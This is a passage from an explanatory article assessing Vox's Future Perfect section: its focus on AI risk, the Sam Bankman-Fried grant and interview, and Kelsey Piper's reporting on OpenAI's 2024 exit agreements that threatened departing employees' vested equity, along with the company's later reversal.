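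These critics were writing about a wider outlook and did not single out Future Perfect. But the section began from much of that outlook, so the objection applies to Future Perfect too.

The 2018 explainer gives the critics some support. Piper did discuss bias, using the example of software that predicts which convicted people will reoffend. Such software learns from the records of a justice system biased against Black and low-income people, so its predictions are likely to be biased too. She then moved on, treating the case as a small-scale version of the problem advanced AI would pose. This is a reasonable way to explain a technical idea, but someone denied parole because of such software would probably want a reporter to find out who sold it and whether it worked. None of the six AI headlines on her 2024 author page is about bias or about AI replacing workers.

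Piper replied mainly that the distant problem was more neglected. She compared AI research to a world in which almost all climate scientists worked on today's droughts and wildfires, and only a very small team planned for the future. Some AI companies had safety teams that dealt only with fairness. This was a strong argument about research in 2018, but it's a weaker one about journalism, because a shortage of safety researchers isn't much evidence of which AI stories news readers were missing.

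The section has also covered present problems. Piper wrote about the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in 2022. In 2025, Walsh attacked Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, for adding to a flood of "AI slop," and Samuel advised people who had come to believe that their chatbot was conscious. The reports on OpenAI's exit agreements were about how the company treated its workers, though much of the interest in them came from people worried about catastrophe.

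The section's attention to unlikely disasters has sometimes served its readers well. In early February 2020, when the United States had fewer than a dozen confirmed cases of COVID-19, Piper warned that it might become a pandemic and stressed the importance of acting early. This warning shows why a newsroom might want someone whose job is to take such possibilities seriously, though it doesn't show that she was right about AI.

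The case for covering AI risk because others neglect it has weakened since 2018. By 2024, California's legislature was voting on a bill about catastrophic AI risk, and some of the richest technology companies were lobbying against it. A section that chooses subjects because others ignore them now needs another reason to keep covering AI risk, such as the size of the stakes or its reporters' access to people inside AI labs.

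## The Bankman-Fried grant and interview

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and pledged to give away his entire fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, according to Fortune (2024).

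Bankman-Fried was also one of effective altruism's most prominent supporters. He and his brother Gabe ran a family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, which promised money to several newsrooms in 2022, including $5 million over three years to ProPublica and $4 million to The Intercept, both for work on pandemics and biosecurity. The foundation gave Vox $200,000 that August for a Future Perfect reporting project planned for 2023. BEMC, the section's largest known donor, seems to have given Future Perfect about nine times as much that year, so the section could survive without Bankman-Fried's money.

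Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* quotes the grant's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress." A Washington Post story, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022), describes a project on climate change, global poverty and other challenges. Neither description mentions AI, but Bankman-Fried had a financial interest in an AI lab. According to White's *The FTX trial, day eleven*, an accounting professor testified at his trial about a $500 million investment in Anthropic, at least $384 million of which had to have come from FTX's customers.

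### Coverage before the collapse

In August 2022, the month the grant arrived, Matthews published a Vox article about how rich and powerful effective altruism had become. In a passage that REDEF excerpted, he described a program in which Bankman-Fried's foundation paid for effective altruists to travel to the Bahamas, housed them for up to six months and gave them $10,000 each. "Pennies weren't exactly being pinched anymore," he wrote. He mentioned in passing that FTX had its headquarters there "for largely regulatory reasons."

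Matthews told readers that he found it hard to write dispassionately about the movement because it had changed his life for the better. He was also afraid that it could collapse, particularly when so much depended on a few very large donors. Three months later, one of those donors was bankrupt. Matthews had given no sign of suspecting that the donor was stealing.

Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried over Zoom that May for a profile, at about the time Vox was accepting his foundation's money. Chris Roush, dean of Quinnipiac University's school of communications, told the Post that news organizations should examine their donors as vigilantly as they examine information from sources. Piper's work on the profile made Future Perfect unusually well placed to do that, though an hour-long Zoom interview with a chief executive is unlikely to reveal a shortfall in a company's accounts.

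Critics faulted the newsrooms that had taken Bankman-Fried's money for failing to expose him. "They all took it, and none of them broke the story," the podcaster Jack Posobiec wrote, as quoted in Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder*. But newsrooms without his money had mostly missed the story too. When the grants were made, many people considered FTX one of the more responsible companies in its industry, and the media executive Richard Tofel recalled that nobody seemed to doubt Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* harshly criticizes the grants but rejects the idea that they bought loyalty or influenced coverage. It objects that newsrooms had come to depend on rich donors at all.

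This earlier coverage is the better test of whether the grant influenced Vox's reporting, because Bankman-Fried could still have given more. But it is weak evidence, because Matthews had sympathized with the movement for years before the grant, and FTX collapsed about three months after Vox received the money, which left little time for any change in tone to show.

### What Bankman-Fried told Piper

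Piper messaged Bankman-Fried on Twitter on 13 November 2022, two days after he gave up control of FTX. She wrote in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself* that she hadn't expected an answer, because people under federal investigation don't usually return requests for comment. He replied late on 15 November, and they exchanged messages for more than an hour. She published the article the next day, largely as screenshots of the conversation.

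In the most important exchange, Piper brought up Bankman-Fried's public assurances that FTX never invested customers' deposits. He said this was "factually accurate," and agreed when she asked whether he meant that, technically, his hedge fund, Alameda Research, had used the money. A customer who read the assurances would have been unlikely to guess that. Bankman-Fried blamed "messy accounting" and said each decision had seemed fine at the time.

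Bankman-Fried had lobbied for new rules on cryptocurrency. When Piper asked whether that was mostly public relations, he answered, "yeah just PR," added an obscenity about regulators, and said they didn't protect customers at all. The Block (2022) reported that after publication he called some of his comments "thoughtless or overly strong" and said regulators had an impossible job.

In the best-known exchange, Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and Bankman-Fried said that much of it was, though not all. Reason took this to mean that his funding of good causes was for show. But according to *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on the EA Forum, the question followed a narrower one about whether there are things a person must not do even for the sake of a great deal of good. He had earlier said there were. On that reading, he was admitting that he had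 misrepresented his moral limits, but he may still have believed in giving his money away. His remark about a "dumb game" that "woke Westerners" play was also unclear. In *New interview with SBF on Will MacAskill, earn to give and EA*, a later interviewer suggested to him that he had meant corporate social responsibility rather than effective altruism.

Some forum readers thought Piper had been too friendly. One pointed out that she responded with three thumbs-up symbols when Bankman-Fried blamed a hacker for hundreds of millions of dollars that left FTX after the bankruptcy filing. Reuters had reported that a "backdoor" in FTX's bookkeeping software let Alameda withdraw customers' deposits without setting off internal warnings, and another reader wished Piper had asked about it. This was a gap in the interview, since a hidden backdoor would be hard to explain as messy accounting. Still,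 her informal questions got him to say things he had not said in his public statements.

The interview damaged Bankman-Fried, but it is weak evidence that Future Perfect would publish something damaging about a donor it still needed. Bankman-Fried told Piper that he had two weeks to raise $8 billion. Vox already had his foundation's $200,000 and could expect no more money from him. By then, any outlet that had taken his money also had a reason to show that it was independent of him.

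Piper risked more by upsetting effective altruists, who were among her readers and sometimes gave her story ideas. She wrote on the forum that Bankman-Fried might have thought one person involved in the movement wouldn't hurt another. "It is not my job to protect EA," she added. The interview is therefore better evidence of her independence from the movement than of the section's independence from its donors.

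### Did he know he was on the record?

Hours after the article came out, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that he had thought he was talking to a friend and had not intended the messages to be public. He asked Piper if she could take the article down, but she left it up. A Vox spokesperson said that, apart from the interview earlier that year, the two had interacted directly only a few times, several years before.

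Piper wrote in a long comment on the forum that she had explained the rules for speaking on and off the record at the start of their May interview, and that Bankman-Fried had been politely impatient because he knew them. He had also given on-the-record interviews to the New York Times and the Washington Post in the previous few days. After the Twitter conversation, she emailed him from her Vox account to tell him she was writing about what he had said and to check that he still controlled his Twitter account. He replied without asking her to keep anything private.

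That email told Bankman-Fried that an article was coming but didn't ask for his consent or mention screenshots. One forum reader argued that Piper hadn't asked because she knew he would refuse. Piper partly agreed. She had expected him to be angry about the tone and contents, and she edited her comment to withdraw a claim that he had been "comfortable" with publication. She also said she had been less careful with him than with most people. She would remind most people that they might be quoted if she wasn't sure they understood, but in this case she felt a duty to find out what had happened to about $10 billion.

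Journalists don't normally need permission to publish what a source tells them. A conversation is off the record only if both sides agree, as White points out, and a source can't impose that condition after publication. Bankman-Fried knew how to ask for that condition. In messages to Frank Chaparro, a reporter at The Block, he typed "OFF THE RECORD" before insulting others in his industry, according to Axios' *SBF's private messages with reporters revealed in court* (2023). He gave Piper no such warning until after her article was published.

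Piper followed the ordinary rules of reporting, and Bankman-Fried had every reason to know that she was working on a story. But he may not have realized that she would publish nearly all of the conversation. Asking him directly would have removed the doubt, but she might have lost the most revealing parts.

The messages came up again at his trial in October 2023. His lawyers tried to keep them from the jury, arguing among other things that they were casual remarks to someone he considered a friend. The prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, replied that if he thought he was speaking privately to someone he trusted, he was probably telling the truth. The idea that he thought the conversation was private doesn't fit well with Piper's belief that he knew he was on the record. The judge let the jury see the messages without having to decide between the two accounts.

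Sassoon later showed the court a document Bankman-Fried had submitted to Congress in support of regulation, and right after it his comment about PR, according to Blockworks' *Judge Kaplan chides Sam Bankman-Fried*. When she asked about the obscenity, he answered, "I said that once," Forkast reported. Roberts (2022), in *The founder of FTX is unraveling before our eyes*, had predicted that such admissions could only get him to prison sooner. The admissions probably hurt his credibility, but the interview may have made little difference to the verdict, because the jury also heard detailed testimony tracing customers' money into investments, property and political donations.

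### Coverage after the collapse

On 12 December 2022, Vox published a longer examination of the movement, *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Matthews, 2022). Matthews called effective altruism's culture "deeply immature and myopic" and said it had enabled Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda. He didn't blame billionaire money as such, longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the distant future), or earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate more).

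The article's defense of billionaire money suited Future Perfect, which had just received some. However, Matthews had worried about large donors in August, and one can think that a movement relies too heavily on a few rich people without objecting to their money in principle. The article also disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded the section $200,000 that August, that the 2023 project was on hold, and that the terms left Future Perfect in control of its content. The Intercept was less consistent about disclosure. It mentioned Bankman-Fried in an article on 11 November without disclosing its own grant from his foundation, and later called the omission a mistake.

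The article's critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2022) thought some of its criticisms were correct and important but that Matthews took them in a mistaken direction. Defector called it "an arrogant defense" of effective altruism. Matthews was plainly willing to criticize a movement he belonged to, although this was much easier after the fraud came to light than it would have been in the summer.

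He was less convincing on what to do with the grant. He wrote that Vox was discussing "the best way to do good with it," and that simply giving it back was complicated because the money might not reach FTX's victims. This was a real difficulty, since there was no restitution fund yet. But it was an odd way to frame the decision when the money might have been stolen from FTX's customers, who had a better claim to it than any charitable cause Vox might choose.

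A week later Vox answered more clearly, saying that it had spent $14,000 before FTX's bankruptcy and would hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created." The next day ProPublica said it would return the full $1.6 million it had received, and would keep the money in a separate account until the authorities decided where it should go. ProPublica (2022) also placed an update above its original announcement of the gift. Vox does not appear to have said publicly whether it handed over the $186,000.

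## OpenAI's exit agreements and the first report

On 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, a day after the company demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. They had led its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined other board members in firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial." Leike wrote only "I resigned." Fortune (2024) reported that several other safety researchers had already left that year, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Asked why he left, Saunders answered "no comment." Because those leaving had explained so little, people outside the company speculated that Sutskever had seen some terrifying breakthrough.

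### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in salary and partly in profit participation units, which are claims on the company's future profits. Many employees got more from the units than from their base salary. The units vested over time, and anyone who left early lost those that had not yet vested. Losing unvested compensation is normal. In 2026, for example, a researcher named Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and got no stock, because it would not have vested for another two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

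Employees who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity, which is supposed to belong to them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, reprinted the relevant clause along with Piper's explanation of it. New employees agreed to sign "a general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI would reduce their units to zero. A separate clause already returned unvested units to the company, so this one had to be about vested units. Piper wrote that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought.

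A general release is normally a departing employee's promise to give up legal claims against the company, such as a claim for unpaid wages. Most people who leave a well-paid job have no such claim and lose little by signing. The *General Release* that OpenAI gave departing employees looked like this at first. In its preamble, the company and the employee agree to settle "any and all claims" arising from the job.

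But OpenAI had added much more, most importantly a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company for the rest of the employee's life. The clause covered opinions as well as secrets, and it applied even to criticism based on public information. Piper gave the example of a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper is low-quality, a remark that might have been enough to break the agreement.

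A confidentiality clause barred former employees from admitting that the agreement existed, so they could not explain their silence by saying they had signed something. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether someone who said only pleasant things about OpenAI meant them.

The document also contained a "noninterference" clause, whose meaning is less clear. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) originally took it to forbid anything that would harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and a later note in the post says he may be right.

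Piper reported that people who signed the agreement could still lose their vested equity if they later broke it. OpenAI could also decide who took part in its tender offers, the sales it arranges so that staff can turn their units into cash. There was no other way to sell the units, so someone who had signed everything might still worry that an unwelcome remark would keep them out of the next sale.

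### How ordinary severance differs

Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the company's exit agreement could lose pay for work they had already done. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers money the employee would not otherwise get, in return for a release of claims and sometimes a promise not to criticize the company. An employee who refuses that deal gives up the extra money but keeps what they have already earned.

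Severance also costs money, so a company has to decide whose silence is worth $50,000, and it may conclude that most people's isn't. OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned, so it could ask everyone to sign at no extra cost.

Some employers put a nondisparagement clause in the job offer instead. When one person told Piper that every company they had worked for did this, she replied that it was much more common, and more ethical, than surprising people with one when they leave. An applicant who dislikes the clause can ask for more money or take another job. OpenAI's staff typically learned the full terms when they were leaving, after years of earning the equity they could now lose.

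It is hard to say how rare this was, because such agreements forbid people from mentioning them. Piper looked for other major companies with similar practices and found only TikTok and an older dispute about Skype. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Piper also wrote that the other leading AI labs had no similar policies, although it later emerged that Anthropic had asked some departing staff not to disparage it.

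AI labs have good reasons for some secrecy, and many people who worry about AI risk want them to guard their technical work so that it doesn't reach someone less careful. OpenAI's staff had already signed confidentiality agreements when they joined, so the nondisparagement clause did nothing more to protect technical secrets. It barred former employees from criticizing the company but not from praising it.

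### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. He quit in April 2024 and told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He later told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it.

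He had already described the loss on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. When a user named simeon_c suggested raising money to compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Another reader asked what he meant, and he confirmed that for every $85 he gave up, the family had $15 left. If the $1.7 million was 85% of the total, the family had about $2 million with the equity and about $300,000 without it.

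| | If he signed | If he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | Kept, unless he later broke the agreement | OpenAI could cancel all of it |
| Family's net worth | About $2 million | About $300,000 |
| Criticizing OpenAI | Forbidden for life | Allowed |
| Saying that the agreement existed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Revealing OpenAI's confidential information | Forbidden | Forbidden |

These figures are rough. Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the equity, which he could have sold only at a tender offer. Refusing did not leave him completely free to speak, because he still had the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined (last row of the table).

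Kokotajlo told the forum that he wanted to be able to criticize the company in the future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. One reader asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another answered that a person who has promised never to criticize a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting one. That argument is strong for someone in his field but wouldn't apply to most of OpenAI's engineers.

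Kokotajlo does not seem to have lost his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that a week after Piper's article, OpenAI told former staff that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement." If he left in April, his 60 days ran out between the end of May and the middle of June, so he could still have changed his mind when the article appeared. But when he made his decision, he expected to lose all the equity OpenAI had threatened to take.

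He may not have been the only person to refuse. Someone close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before him who hadn't signed, but Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI around the same time, has also said that he had no nondisparagement obligations to it.

### Piper's article of 17 May

Before Piper's article, Kokotajlo had said publicly that he gave up equity to avoid signing something, and readers of the LessWrong thread tried to work out what he meant. One reader thought he was probably describing unvested equity, which people normally lose by quitting. Another guessed that OpenAI had made vested equity depend on signing, but added, "I am really not confident."

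Piper (2024) had seen the exit agreement, and reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that its ban on criticism lasted for life and that the agreement itself was secret. She also confirmed that people could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later spoke out. The reader who had suspected that the equity was unvested then added a correction to the thread, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal."

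The article thus gave evidence that one man's experience reflected a company policy. Piper also had several former employees as sources, and both she and her Vox colleague Sigal Samuel had contacted OpenAI before publication but did not get a reply in time. About a day later, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about canceling equity, so Piper's central claim was almost certainly true.

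Piper was less convincing when she wrote that there was "a very clear reason" why former staff were so quiet. The agreement was surely part of the reason, but Kokotajlo had not signed it and had still said fairly little, partly because he was "a bit scared of media attention." Sutskever may have meant his kind words about OpenAI.

The silence was also less complete than Piper suggested. On the morning of 17 May, Leike explained his resignation, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). It is unclear whether he had signed the agreement by then. If he hadn't, he broke no promise by speaking, but he may have risked his equity.

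Piper mixed her reporting with opinion. She counted herself among "those of us who care deeply" about AI going well, and she concluded that OpenAI's leaders had probably never intended to let the world have much say in what they built. The contract is weak evidence for that, since a company might use harsh exit terms because its lawyers wanted every possible advantage, whatever its leaders thought about public oversight. The contract is much better evidence that OpenAI was making it harder for outsiders to learn what its former staff thought.

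Piper's connection to effective altruism probably helped her get the story. Some of the former employees who criticized OpenAI had ties to the movement, and Kokotajlo first described his choice on a forum that many of its members read. Piper often looked for stories in such places, which brought her closer to people who knew something important. They were risking a lot of money by talking to her and probably wanted a reporter who understood why the agreement mattered.

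### Samuel's article on lost trust

On the same day, Vox published *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel's article about why the safety researchers were leaving. Samuel counted at least five other safety-minded employees who had quit or lost their jobs since the board tried to fire Altman. Her sources described a loss of faith in Altman among these employees, not a secret breakthrough. One called the loss "a process of trust collapsing bit by bit."

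Samuel told readers that few employees would speak publicly, partly because of the exit agreements. She therefore relied on anonymous sources, whose motives readers could not judge. Kokotajlo did speak publicly. He told her he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do). He said he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders. If he had signed the agreement, he could have lost his equity for saying so.

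There are reasons to be cautious about the article. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* points out that most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman when the board fired him, and that a law firm's investigation later cleared him. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI might have neglected safety because its competitors were moving fast, which would not require Altman to have been dishonest. People who quit are also more likely to be unhappy than people who stay.

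Even so, Samuel's account has held up fairly well. The people who left were not alone in their complaint. According to Lawfare, the board had also said it could not trust Altman to share safety information candidly. Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it dissolved the team after about ten months. The team had received only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation.

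More people left that summer. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on AI's long-term risks had gone. He was a critic of the company by then, and his figure was an estimate, but it fits the pattern Samuel described in May.

### Could OpenAI have enforced it?

Piper thought the agreement might not hold up in court. No court appears to have ruled on it, and much of the public discussion came from people who raised some serious doubts but had seen only parts of the contract.

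One was about what "general release" meant. OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a release when they left, but not to its wording. If OpenAI could add any terms it liked, vested equity was never secure, because the company could add something that nobody would accept. If the phrase had its usual meaning, an employee could have sent OpenAI a plain waiver of legal claims within the 60 days and kept both the equity and the freedom to speak. The clause favors the second reading, because it describes a release of claims about "all matters relating to the Partnership" and doesn't mention criticism.

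Another doubt was about what employees got in return. A valid contract normally requires each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. Vox later reported that the only consideration was equity the employee had already earned, and letting people keep what they already own is not usually enough. The agreement would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had given the employee something new, such as a promise not to disparage them either.

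OpenAI might have argued that profit participation units differed from ordinary shares and had come with conditions from the start. thezvi considered this defense but thought Altman had undermined it by calling the units vested equity in his public apology. Oliver Habryka raised another problem for the company in the same LessWrong discussion. If, as OpenAI said, people could always keep their equity without signing, then those who did sign seemed to have received nothing for it.

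Laws that protect employees' speech would have protected some kinds of criticism. California protects workers who disclose conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful. In 2023 the federal labor board ruled against severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, because they interfered with workers' right to discuss their working conditions. Both rules may fail to protect a safety researcher who thinks OpenAI's plans are legal but reckless. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees for free, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity.

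A former employee would thus have had a good chance of winning in court. But OpenAI controlled the units and the tender offers, so it could have canceled someone's equity or kept them out of a sale without suing. The former employee would then have had to sue a company worth about $80 billion, without access to the money in dispute.

Kokotajlo's figures show how large that risk would have been. Suppose he had signed, later wanted to criticize OpenAI, and was 90% sure a court would side with him. A 10% chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $170,000, more than half of everything else his family owned. He would also have had legal fees. His family would have carried all of the risk, even though the public might have benefited from his criticism.

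The secrecy clause made the agreement even harder to challenge. Former employees could not safely compare their contracts or warn colleagues who were about to leave, and they would have struggled to find others to share the cost of a lawsuit. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had met many people who found their confidentiality agreements so unclear that they shared almost nothing about the organizations involved. Piper said that many of the former employees she spoke to feared Altman himself more than losing their equity.

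OpenAI never canceled anyone's vested equity, but that is poor evidence that the clause did no harm. If nearly everyone signed and then kept quiet, the company had no need to carry out its threat.

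## OpenAI's denials, the leaked documents and the reversal

OpenAI responded to Piper's first article after Vox published it on Friday, 17 May 2024. A spokesperson told Piper, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity," and said the company would not do so if people left without signing a release or a nondisparagement agreement.

This did not deny Piper's main point, which was that OpenAI had made the threat, whether or not it had ever carried it out. The promise about the future was harder to reconcile with the contract she had seen, and sources close to OpenAI told her they understood it to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

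Altman conceded more in a post on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement, but he admitted that the earlier exit documents had contained a provision about potentially canceling equity. He wrote that the provision should never have been there, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

He also said that OpenAI had been revising its exit paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it. This offer was of little use to people who wanted to criticize OpenAI, because they would have had to ask its chief executive, whom many of Piper's sources feared, for the freedom to do so.

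Other executives repeated the apology inside the company. In a message leaked to Vox, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, so the provision seems to be about as old as the equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements to 2017 or earlier. If both dates are right, OpenAI was already asking departing staff never to criticize it when it added the provision, which gave it a way to make them agree.

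### The leaked documents

Vox published Piper's second article on Wednesday, 22 May. She had hundreds of pages of leaked documents, including the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. OpenAI had cited the incorporation documents to one departing employee as the source of its authority over his units. Piper read them and confirmed that they gave OpenAI that much power. She then looked for who had set up the arrangement and found three signatures, all Altman's. She messaged her boss that night, a Sunday and probably 19 May, to ask for a call.

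The documents confirmed that OpenAI could cancel the units of people who didn't sign and decide who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce a fired employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company." This gave current employees a reason to avoid angering their managers, because they could lose equity they had earned years earlier if they were fired.

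OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, even though the equity clause allowed 60. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days." Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity," and that the company was "just doing things by the book." OpenAI seems to have given more time to people who kept asking for it. But a week is not long to find a lawyer and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars, and most people gave in.

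One former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him a second set of documents, in which it dropped its threat to cancel his units but said that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it arranged. The change suggests that OpenAI doubted its original threat would survive a legal challenge, though it may have just wanted a threat that was easier to carry out.

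When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work." That didn't answer the question, which was about people who had refused to sign.

Nothing links a particular grant to this investigation. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labor law for the article, and Izzie Ramirez helped her with the documents. Vox also published the key documents, and a day later it added three versions of the exit paperwork. Readers could therefore check Piper's main claims without trusting her, Vox or the section's donors, which is a better safeguard of accuracy than an editorial firewall.

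### What OpenAI threatened and what it took

Nobody appears to have shown that OpenAI ever canceled a former employee's vested units. That week, the company repeatedly denied having done so, including in a memo to former staff, who were most likely to notice if the denial was false. The leaked documents can't settle the question, because a letter threatening to cancel someone's equity doesn't show whether the company later did it.

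Futurism thought the denial seemed to contradict Kokotajlo, who had said he gave up his equity when he left. But both accounts can be true, because he could have given up on the money before OpenAI took any step to cancel his units. In hindsight, Piper put it too strongly when she wrote that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum.

The evidence that OpenAI threatened departing employees is conclusive. In its separation letter, and in emails to people who had asked for more time, OpenAI warned them that they could lose vested equity if they left without signing. It later acknowledged in a memo to former staff that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units. Piper was right about the threats, and OpenAI does not appear to have disputed that any of the documents were genuine.

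OpenAI's assurance that it had never canceled anyone's units was not very reassuring, because the company had also threatened to exclude former employees from tender offers. Suppose a former employee owned $1.7 million in units, roughly what Kokotajlo had. If OpenAI kept the employee out of every sale, Altman could still truthfully say that nobody had taken the units. But the employee couldn't use them to buy a house or pay a lawyer, and they might lose value before the employee could ever sell.

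Former staff can be in a difficult position even when nobody is retaliating. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 in equity that he thought was overvalued. Nothing connects his situation to an exit agreement, but it suggests how much a private company can affect people's finances by controlling when they sell their shares.

### The release of former staff

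Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at OpenAI's weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI said in an email to Piper for her second article that it was contacting former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement. It would tell them that their vested equity was safe and release them from the promise not to criticize the company.

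Vox added a fuller statement from OpenAI that evening. The company said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and was "incredibly sorry" to be doing so only now. But it would not release people from mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them.

OpenAI sent the memo to former staff on Thursday, 23 May. Altman had invited worried people to come to him, but now the company was writing to them itself. thezvi noticed that OpenAI also said it would not enforce the nonsolicitation clauses, which typically stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. It also told current staff about the change.

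Andrew Carr, a former employee, and a handful of others publicly confirmed that they had received the memo. Their statements are good evidence that the release was real, but a poor guide to how many people it reached. Anyone OpenAI had not released might still have felt unable to say so, because the old agreement forbade people to mention the agreement itself. thezvi urged former staff to announce that they were free to criticize OpenAI, even if they did not want to criticize it.

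The exception for mutual agreements probably covered few people, but they may have been important ones. Most employees can't persuade an employer to promise silence in return for theirs, so those who did were probably senior. thezvi thought Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, might well have such an agreement. OpenAI had a fair reason for the exception, since otherwise a former executive could attack the company while it had to keep its own promise, but it could also have offered to cancel both promises.

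One person asked Carr whether the memo was legally binding, which was a reasonable question because OpenAI had received nothing in return for its promise. The company would probably still have had trouble suing someone who had relied on its written assurance. OpenAI also didn't mention tender offers, which it still controlled, in either the memo or its statement to Vox. Piper called the reversal "a huge step forward" from Altman's first apology, but argued that OpenAI should also promise never to stop people from selling their equity because they had criticized it or refused to sign something.

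Piper's reporting for Vox almost certainly led OpenAI to release former employees from the old terms sooner, and it may be the only reason they were released. Altman and Kwon both said that the company had found the problem before the first article, and that may be true. But OpenAI was still using the old terms in an exit agreement that Lightcap signed on 29 April 2024, roughly when it was supposed to be fixing them. Changing the forms for future leavers would also not have helped people who had already signed, and OpenAI seems to have announced their release only after Piper came back with the documents.

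### What Altman knew

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. His claim in May 2024 that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity therefore got a lot of attention. The signatures in Piper's documents are the main evidence against that claim.

| Document | Who signed it | What it contained |
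|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | A demand that people sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap | The ban on criticism, in exchange for equity the employee had already earned |
| Incorporation documents, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | The power to cancel vested units and to decide who could sell |

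Kwon's position is the most awkward because the letter with his signature contained a plainly worded threat that people could lose their equity. Someone on his staff may have added the signature to a standard form, but he was still responsible for the letter. It's hard to see how the policy could have surprised him.

The case against Altman is less direct. In his apology he said he hadn't known about a provision in the exit documents, and Piper did not report finding his signature on them. But he signed incorporation documents that contained the same threat. His signature proves that he approved those documents and makes him responsible for their contents. It is weaker evidence that he read every clause or remembered it 13 months later, because chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers.

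Still, this was an unusual clause in an important document. If Altman knew that almost everyone who left was promising never to criticize the company, he had reason to wonder what they were getting in return. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not explain how it had happened.

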